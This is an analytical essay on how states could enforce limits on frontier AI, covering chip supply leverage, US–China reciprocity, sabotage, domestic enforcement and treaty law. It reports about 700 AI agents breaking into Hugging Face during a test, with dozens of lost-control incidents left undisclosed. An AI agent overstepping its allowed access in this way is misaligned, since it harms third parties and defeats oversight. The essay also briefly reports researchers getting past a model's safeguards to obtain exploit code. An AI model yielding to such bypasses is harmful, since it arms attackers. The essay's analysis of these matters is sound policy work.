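Washington has a hold on many of the same suppliers, which is the main difficulty with this view. Under its export law, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. ASML builds the light sources for its best machines in California, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all use American equipment. Through these rules and extensive diplomacy, the United States has persuaded or compelled foreign suppliers to restrict sales to China. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands could easily do the same to the United States. TSMC has also started making advanced chips in Arizona, where American authorities could order the factory to keep working. The partners Dina names in Anthropic's infrastructure deals are also American, and they may prefer renegotiating to seeing a large customer fail.

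American control of supplies is incomplete. If Washington answered a Taiwanese embargo by cutting off equipment for TSMC's factories, it would prolong the shortage it wanted to end. It would more likely threaten to impose tariffs or to withdraw military support, which would not damage its own chip supply.

The hold over Chinese developers has been firmer, but governments have already used much of it. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to its main export blacklist between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. A threat to withhold chips has little effect on a developer that already cannot buy them. To regain some influence, an AI regime would first have to offer certified Chinese developers better supplies, which it could later take away.

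China is making itself harder to threaten by using more domestic chips. Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker, doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026 and adapted its chips to run GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese chips, but Hong Kong's The Standard also reports, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, that Zhipu is using more domestic hardware. Neither report shows that Chinese chips can replace foreign ones in the largest training runs. Huawei and ZTE are better evidence of how a Chinese company copes when foreign supplies stop.

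### Would the supplier states act?

Past behaviour gives little reason to expect the four supplier states to act against the United States. None has cut American companies off from advanced chips or the tools to make them, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened controls on chipmaking equipment for China in 2023 after American lobbying. Japan and Taiwan have used supplies as leverage, but against less powerful countries. Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials for South Korea in 2019, and Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in September 2025 but suspended them within days.

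In the autumn of 2025, the Netherlands took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The chips were simple and worth far less than a frontier AI model.

Taiwan would probably be the last to defy the United States, which sells it most of its weapons and might help defend it against China. North American customers also provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so a chip embargo would wreck Taiwan's most important company. Taiwan is also not a UN member, and China would object to its joining an international AI body as a state. South Korea and Japan host large numbers of American troops, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to bring some equipment into their factories in China. The Netherlands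 could defy the United States more easily because it belongs to a large trading bloc, and its government published September's call for international control of frontier AI, but it relies on NATO for its defence.

The free-rider problem would be worse with chips, because a developer needs chips and memory together. Either Taiwan or South Korea could delay the developer's expansion alone, so each could leave the other to act. The coalition's rule that all members act at once is meant to solve this, but South Korea's government would still have to trust Taiwan and the Netherlands to keep their word.

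Governments that wanted to punish an American developer would more plausibly start by banning its products in their own markets than by embargoing chips. A ban would cost them much less, and their businesses could switch to another American model. If enough governments joined, the company would lose a substantial part of its income, unless the US government covered the loss.

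## The view that only a rival superpower can enforce the rules

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for part of their defence. China does not, and it has its own frontier developers, a huge market and nuclear weapons. If an American company broke the rules, Beijing could respond without worrying about losing American protection, and Washington could respond just as freely to a Chinese breach. Supporters of this view conclude that only the two superpowers could hold each other's national champions to account.

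In the earlier invented example, a rival superpower stood to lose only 15 units from retaliation, so it had reason to enforce the rules. But it still needed a penalty that would outweigh the target's gain from the breach. A treaty between the superpowers might provide that penalty, because each would have slowed its AI development on condition that the other did the same. If one side cheated, the other could speed up its development again or withdraw some other benefit.

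Beijing cannot revoke an American company's licence, so it would instead warn Washington that Chinese developers would begin forbidden training runs of their own unless American officials stopped the company. The American government would then have to weigh one company's gain against the loss of China's restraint.

### Why both sides might hold back

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But each might do better still by cheating while the other held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this incentive with an example in which a state loses 1 unit by building nuclear weapons but can take 2 from its rival if its rival has none.

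| | State B refrains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A refrains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| **State A builds** | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

State A does better by building whether or not State B does, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if State B holds back and −1 instead of −2 if State B builds. The same is true of State B, so both build and each gets −1, when each would have got 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other will.

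AI comes closer to a stag hunt if a forbidden model might escape its makers' control. Suppose this risk lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5 units as soon as either builds. A state that builds alone now gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither wants to go first. But each would still build if it expected the other to, because it would get −2.5 by building and −3.5 by holding back. Vice President JD Vance expressed the fear that the other side will build when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which quotes him, calls this the assurance dilemma.

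Reciprocity can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma if the two states face the same choice repeatedly. A state that cheats gains 1 unit now, then loses 1 unit in every later period because its rival builds too. At the discount factor that Downs and colleagues used for tariffs, 0.95, the later losses total 19 units in present value, so cheating leaves the state 18 units worse off.

That calculation assumes that the rival can still respond. Suppose instead that cheating has a chance q of producing a permanent lead, worth 1 unit in every period, or 20 units today. Cheating then pays if

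20q − 18(1 − q) > 0

which is true once q exceeds about 47 per cent. A state that patiently weighs its future losses would still cheat if it thought it had an even chance of pulling away for good.

### Whether the rival can respond in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) judges a US–China agreement by how much time each country would have to respond to a secret advance by the other. It applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 once AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The paper finds that the agreement would hold only while each side had time to react.

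Suppose, using invented figures, that a nine-month lead would be decisive, and that the rival would need three months to confirm a breach and four to restart its own programme. It would then restart two months before the lead became decisive. If better algorithms cut the decisive lead to six months, the rival would restart a month too late, and its threat to resume would no longer deter a breach.

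The two countries would also start from unequal positions, since Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On the same figures, an American developer would need only two more months to reach a decisive lead, while a Chinese developer would first have to close the gap. China's threat to resume would therefore be weaker than America's, unless the agreement let China catch up first or restricted the leader more tightly.

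Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their AI chips for permitted uses, which shortens the time others have to respond to a violation. They estimate that a country without chips or factories to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. A country whose monitored data centres are already full of chips could break out quickly. The other superpower could also resume quickly, but that would do little to protect it if the first to move wins.

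The draft treaty lets Washington and Beijing each verify compliance independently. The treaty's technical staff must pass everything they receive to both governments unfiltered. On-site inspections are easier to block. The host must grant access within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus, and the host has a say in choosing the inspectors. As long as the Council consists only of the two superpowers, either can block an inspection on its own territory.

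The superpowers have accepted intrusive checks before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of 1987, when Washington and Moscow agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly also say that states can constrain, verify and audit AI development.

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, tries to give governments more time by moving the trigger earlier. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. When these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone had built the dangerous model. She accepts that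 verification will never be perfect and aims to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy. Earlier triggers would help with detection, but a state would still need a way to impose serious consequences on a rival that ignored them.

### Racing as a punishment for racing

Resuming development is a strange penalty in a treaty that exists because development is dangerous. Whether a state would do it depends on how much risk a second builder adds. In the stag hunt above, the risk lowered both states' payoffs by 1.5 units whether one or both of them built, so a state whose rival had cheated was better off building too. If each builder instead added its own 1.5 units of risk, that state would end up at −4 if it built and −3.5 if it held back. A government that sincerely feared frontier AI might then do nothing, and its rival could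 predict that.

The penalty could also give the company that broke the rules what it wanted, because the treaty's collapse would leave it free to carry on training. *Who Can Say No?* argues that the capital committed to Anthropic's computing deals is a bet on speed. Investors who have made that bet might welcome a treaty's collapse. Reciprocity hurts the company only if its own government stops it to save the agreement.

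Arms control offers some evidence of how enforcement by a rival works in practice. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Russia kept its missile, and the limit disappeared for both sides. When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia later suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic warheads, and accused the United States of failing to comply. The United States then withheld some of the data it owed Russia under the treaty, a milder form of reciprocity, but Russia did not return to full participation before the treaty expired in 2026.

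In all three cases the aggrieved state had the power to respond and did so, which supports part of the rival-superpower view. None of the responses brought the other side back into compliance. But these are cases in which deterrence failed, and cases in which fear of a response kept a government from cheating would leave much less evidence.

Finke's survey of exit clauses suggests that a superpower could easily use resumption as a threat. Several nuclear treaties let a party leave when "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, and the party decides when that has happened. START required six months' notice and New START three. Finke proposes four months, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. He also recommends that an AI agreement run for five years and be extendable by two. A superpower that suspected its rival could refuse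 to extend it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues do not list resuming AI development among the penalties in their draft, because they want to punish a breach without starting a second dangerous programme. But the penalties they do list require either American and Chinese agreement in the Council or a superpower willing to act alone.

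### Throttling a rival's AI industry

A superpower could also punish its rival by slowing the rival's developers while continuing to restrain its own. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a threat of this kind in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They argue that Beijing will not sign a "pacing" deal, meaning an agreed slowdown, that keeps China permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to slow China's developers to secure a deal that restrains both countries.

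A US threat to throttle China's AI progress changes Beijing's alternative to a deal. Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 8 units, a mutual slowdown at 6, and a race in which the United States throttles its progress at 3. China would reject the slowdown if the alternative were an unrestricted race, but accept it if the alternative were being throttled. Washington could use the same threat to enforce the deal afterwards. The most obvious way to throttle China is to restrict its access to chips and computing power, which would not require an American company to train anything forbidden.

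Washington already restricts many of these supplies, so it would have to ease its controls as part of the deal to be able to reimpose them after a breach. China would then have to trust Washington not to reimpose them for an unrelated reason. China would also want comparable leverage over American developers, and its closest equivalent is its control of rare earths.

Washington might not follow through. During 2025 the two countries imposed heavy trade and technology restrictions on each other and then negotiated to remove them. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration then held back from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The United States held back even though it was China's peer and had both a grievance and the means to respond. A forbidden training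 run might alarm Washington more than espionage did, but the episode suggests that 15 units may underestimate what even a superpower would lose from retaliation.

Washington may also use the controls to bargain for something else. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and firmly enforcing limits on chips and computing power, and expects a course between the two. If Washington eased its chip controls to get a trade deal, tightening them after an AI breach would put that deal at risk.

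Smaller trade benefits would be easier to withdraw but would deter less. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi proposed mutual tariff cuts. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* estimates that the cuts would raise American goods exports by $10.3 billion a year and Chinese exports by $11.0 billion. Either government could cancel its cuts after a breach, but the annual exports at stake for each country are worth less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

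Beijing would also have reason to see throttling as an attempt to hold China back. The United States was restricting China's chips long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, so a safety penalty would be hard to distinguish from the existing policy. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange in which the writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had spent years building nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark in an opinion piece, but it shows how someone in Beijing could take an offer of safety talks as a trap.

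American officials might also suspect China of urging restraint in public while its developers caught up in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race, and that China is not obviously trying to win one, at least in public. It suggests that some of the Americans who warn of a Chinese threat are sincere and that others exaggerate it on purpose. A penalty works best when the target believes that complying would end it. If each government thinks the other will seek an advantage regardless, neither has much reason to comply.

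### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. They argue that if one superpower tried to build AI that could dominate another, the other would sabotage the project first, by covert cyberattack if possible and by physical attack on data centres if necessary. Since each side knows this, neither should risk a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

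Unlike resuming the race, sabotage would stop or delay the dangerous model without adding another. It also needs no vote, and the company's home government cannot cancel its effect by paying compensation. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Protective Actions can include sabotage, and any member may complain that another has misused them.

An attack on a superpower's data centres could start a war. A government might accept that risk to prevent a rival from dominating it permanently, but hardly to punish a company for exceeding a training limit by half. Developers could therefore commit many smaller breaches without making sabotage worthwhile. Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence because a saboteur has to strike before the rival's project succeeds, based on an estimate of its progress, whereas a nuclear state can wait until it is attacked before retaliating.

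Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet cyberattack wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges but did not end its nuclear programme. Iran was also far less able to retaliate than the United States or China would be.

### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China have made one earlier promise about AI at the highest level. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). That promise requires little of AI companies, and neither government has to give up a model it wants to keep the promise.

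Trump and Xi put AI on the agenda when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponization and runaway AI as the main risks. By September, fears of catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 8 September, Bessent nonetheless ruled out a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reported his remark and urged the administration to seek more modest results, including an "AI red phone" for emergencies and a shared definition of a threat serious enough to make both countries slow down. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

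September's diplomacy produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could help each government learn of an accident sooner and avoid mistaking it for an attack, but it does not give either government a promise to enforce. An enforceable promise would need something like the shared definition, because a government can hardly punish a breach before both sides agree on what counts as one.

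Some reports claimed that the two governments had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Rhodium Group describes the proposed tariff cuts as the summit's most concrete outcome. Binding limits on frontier models would have been a far bigger result than tariff cuts worth roughly $10 billion a year to each side's exporters, so any guardrails were probably a statement of intent at most.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for countries to coordinate. Trump's position does not rule out a narrow bilateral pact. Xi's position commits him to little until he has to say what Chinese developers would give up. China also insists that any rules bind American companies equally. The rival-superpower view depends on both countries having already accepted a restriction that each could threaten to abandon, and as of December 2026 neither has.

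### Countries outside the bargain

To contain frontier AI for long, the superpowers would have to impose their agreement on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the superpowers to enforce the limits with inducements first and sanctions where necessary.

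Other countries would have no comparable way to enforce the rules against the superpowers. France or India could complain about an American developer, but neither has a halted frontier programme so large that restarting it would worry Washington. They would have to persuade Beijing to act, and Beijing might prefer to stay silent in return for a concession on trade or Taiwan. If an American model harmed mainly European or Indian users, its developer would have little to fear from this kind of enforcement.

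## The view that the company's own government must impose the penalty

If Beijing will not act for them, France or India could ask Washington to punish the American developer. Washington already has the legal authority to do so, and no foreign government would have to give up trade or risk a war. Supporters of this view think an AI regime should get each government to enforce the common rules at home, help those that find this hard, and spend little effort on penalties between states.

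### Managing compliance

Chayes and Chayes set out the theory behind this approach in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), starting from how governments work day to day. Officials spend years negotiating a treaty, so the final text usually suits their country reasonably well. Ministries then build the rules into their routines and don't constantly reassess whether compliance still benefits the country. Governments also feel some duty to keep their agreements, and one that breaks them has to explain itself to others whose cooperation it needs.

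The vague wording and weak administration that they blamed for most breaches would immediately cause problems for a limit on AI training. Developers would ask whether further training of an existing model counted towards the limit, and whether they had to add together runs in several data centres. A company could exceed the limit in good faith, and its government might lack the staff to notice. This is a common problem when a treaty requires states to regulate private companies.

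The remedy is to manage compliance. Members file regular reports, a secretariat checks them, experts help weak regulators, and a government suspected of a breach has to justify itself at repeated meetings. Chayes and Chayes thought this pressure did more than sanctions could, because modern states get much of what they want through international bodies and need to stay in good standing in them.

A dispute over a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk partly fits the theory. The United States spotted the radar in 1983 and complained that its location violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow denied this for years, then admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the station. No international body had penalized the Soviet Union, but Washington had refused to conclude a new arms treaty until the radar was removed, so American pressure contributed to the decision along with persuasion.

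Downs and colleagues replied that good compliance mostly reflects shallow treaties. A developer that breaks a limit to gain a decisive lead understands the rules. Its government would then have to use the law against a company it wants to succeed, as both superpowers have done before.

### How Washington took Fable off the market

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any mandatory licence, as Reddy notes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Ten days after the order was signed, the government forced a commercial model off the market.

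Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while a few trusted partners used Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards, prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the competing accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

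At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it complied within hours by switching off both models for everyone. But it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

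The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the department cited. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence use in countries such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for a ban covering all foreigners. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is doubtful that either covers people who only send questions to a model, since they never receive the model, and the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

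Anthropic and the government negotiated an end to the dispute. Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Government researchers tested the classifier. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it lifted the controls. Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with its tests, and computing power for its research.

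This is the best evidence that a home government can enforce a revocation. The US government needed one letter and a few hours, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state five days just to explain itself. It also acted against Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, three days after a major release. But the order covered only access to two finished models. Anthropic kept both and could go on training others.

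Anthropic was also out of favour with the government. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' comparable models. The episode therefore shows that Washington can stop a leading developer, but leaves open whether it would stop one it favoured.

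### GPT-5.6, California and the White House accord

The government treated OpenAI more gently. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, but it waited for Commerce Department staff to do more testing before releasing the model to the public on 9 July.

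Administration officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had approved AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau could use the "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he testified the Anthropic letter had not gone through the interagency review that a licence application normally gets.

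OpenAI began showing the model to officials before the Fable order, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain why it cooperated, though it probably helped. As the managerial school would expect, a government with a severe power in reserve can often get what it wants by asking. It can also quietly drop the request. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a secret, de facto licensing system, and outsiders cannot check whether Washington applies it evenly.

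US states can act when the federal government does not. In July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

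California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted every person misled as a separate violation, which could make the total much larger. California is also seeking any profits from the alleged conduct. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. The case is pending, but it shows that officials in Washington who protect a company do not control everyone in the country who can punish it.

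The federal government's main initiative since the summer has no penalties. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI of all kinds. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines they accepted in December. By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards, and it should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord consists almost entirely of management practices, which could produce useful information about breaches, but it creates no licence that anyone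 could revoke.

### China's penalties on Ant and Didi

Beijing has treated some of its most successful companies more harshly. Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been the largest share offering in history. In late October Ma publicly criticized China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was to start. Ant then had to reorganize under closer supervision, and it still has not listed.

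Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 although Chinese regulators had urged it to wait. Within days the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 the agency fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting and handling personal data. It also fined Didi's two top executives a million yuan each. Didi had already left the New York exchange by then. Its app did not return to Chinese stores until January 2023.

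Both penalties were severe enough to change a company's behavior, and no foreign government could have imposed them. China can also keep an AI model off its market by withholding registration. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register the service.

But neither Ant nor Didi was a frontier AI developer, and both had challenged the state's authority. If a company broke a foreign limit on training to put China ahead, Beijing might welcome it. The leadership has also become friendlier to technology companies since it fined Didi. Xi invited Ma and other founders to a public meeting in February 2025 and encouraged them to expand.

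### Acting on a foreign body's finding

In each of these cases, officials acted for domestic reasons. American officials feared that hackers would misuse Fable and GPT-5.6, California wanted to protect its residents, and Chinese regulators worried about financial risk, data and the Party's control. None was enforcing an international body's finding. An AI regime would sometimes need a government to punish a breach that mainly endangered foreigners, or that the government considered trivial.

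In the first invented example, the breach was worth 30 units to the superpower's developer and government together. If its harm fell evenly on everyone in the world, Washington would stop the breach out of self-interest only when the total harm exceeded about 710 units, nearly 24 times the gain, because Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. For China, with about 17 per cent, the threshold would be about six times the gain. Washington would have ample reason to stop a breach that exposed American banks to hackers, because so much of the harm would fall at home, but it might not stop one that created a modest risk of a global catastrophe.

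A foreign finding could change this calculation if ignoring it led other states to restrict trade or led China to resume its own forbidden training. The home government would then enforce the rules partly to avoid those consequences. The fourth view therefore depends in part on pressure from markets and rivals, as the other views do.

Washington could also have a diplomatic reason to act. Around the start of September, Chinese state television demanded that the United States prove its rules worked against its own companies, naming Anthropic, before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this demand through the June restrictions and the state investigations. Punishing its own developers could therefore help Washington obtain restraint from Beijing, but the form of the penalty matters. Because the Fable order was written to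 exclude foreigners, the European Commission objected that Europeans were losing access on the basis of nationality, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

An international finding could also help domestic enforcers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. International inspectors might have supplied the missing details, and a U.S. state could use their report as evidence even if the president ignored it.

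Yet an American court would not enforce the finding just because a treaty required the country to obey it. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the ruling, but Texas refused.

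The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the international court's ruling bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts could not enforce it. The UN Charter commits each member to "undertake to comply" with such rulings, which he read as a promise of future action by the political branches. He added that the Charter's remedy for noncompliance was an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, so the country had kept the option of not complying. The president could not turn the ruling into domestic law by himself. Congress passed no statute to do so, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

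The case weakens Dodge and Hochberg's claim that American courts would hold the country to an AI treaty. It also shows that a president willing to impose the penalty may not be enough. If the president accepted a finding against a developer, the Commerce Department could again try to restrict foreign access with an export-control letter. It would find it much harder to stop a training run that used American chips and staff in Texas.

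### What the implementing law would have to contain

A treaty can have direct effect in American courts if its text makes that clear, but a statute would be much safer, and the government would need one anyway to run a licensing system. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum on whether existing American law allows the government to license AI hardware, training and release, concludes that a comprehensive system would almost certainly need new legislation. Under the Defense Production Act, for instance, the president might in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing conditions, but according to the memorandum, this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act.

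The statute would first have to prohibit anyone from training, using or releasing a covered model without a licence. Covering internal use would close the gap in the Fable order, which left Anthropic with both models. An agency would need authority to inspect data centres and shut down the relevant systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would supply part of this. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop, the bill would let a federal cybersecurity agency order developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

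Congress would then have to decide what happens when the international body finds a breach. To make revocation likely, the statute could require the agency to suspend the licence within, say, seven days unless Congress voted to stop it. An American court might object to letting an international body decide the matter. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, as binding American law. A more cautious statute would itself define the forbidden conduct and require a temporary suspension after a finding, while an American agency reviewed the evidence. That would be easier to defend in court, but it would give the home government another chance to excuse the company.

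The developer would need notice of the evidence and a prompt hearing. Commerce gave Anthropic no specific details of its security concern in the June letter, and a court could easily overturn a permanent revocation issued with so little explanation. The statute should also specify who decides when to restore the licence. If the home government decides alone, it can restore the licence after a token fix, much as the IMF readmitted well-connected borrowers early. The law could make restoration depend on a report from the international inspectors and forbid the government from compensating the company for its losses.

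A national security exception would be the hardest clause to negotiate. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it made the banned conduct a crime at home but let the president refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security. A president who regarded an AI developer as essential to national defence could use a similar clause to protect it from almost any finding. Congress would probably not pass the law without such an exception, but narrower wording might allow only a delay, of 30 days for example, and require the president to explain the decision to Congress.

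The statute could also let outside groups sue an agency that failed to act, as American environmental laws do, though the groups would have to show that the breach had harmed them. Congress could later repeal even a strict statute while the treaty remained in force.

China could write the same provisions into its own law, and the Standing Committee of its legislature could adopt them quickly. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so no judge could compel the leadership to revoke a licence against its will. Foreign governments would therefore have to judge China's compliance by whether the developer's data centres stopped running.

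## Whether a superpower can absorb a penalty or hit back

If a developer's home government refuses to punish it, other states must either leave the breach unpunished or impose a penalty themselves. The four views differ on how a superpower would respond. Pessimists think it would absorb the penalty, or retaliate until the others gave up. Those who look to foreign suppliers or a rival superpower think some penalties would do it too much harm to ignore. More than a century of sanctions between governments provides evidence on this, although few targets were as strong as the United States or China.

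### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is about twenty years old. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000, divided into 204 cases because some had several targets or phases. It gives each case up to four points for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and up to four for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two. A score of 9 or more counts as a success, even if the state only partly achieved its goal and sanctions helped only a little. By this standard, 70 cases succeeded, or 34 per cent. The rate was about half for modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 per cent for major policy changes.

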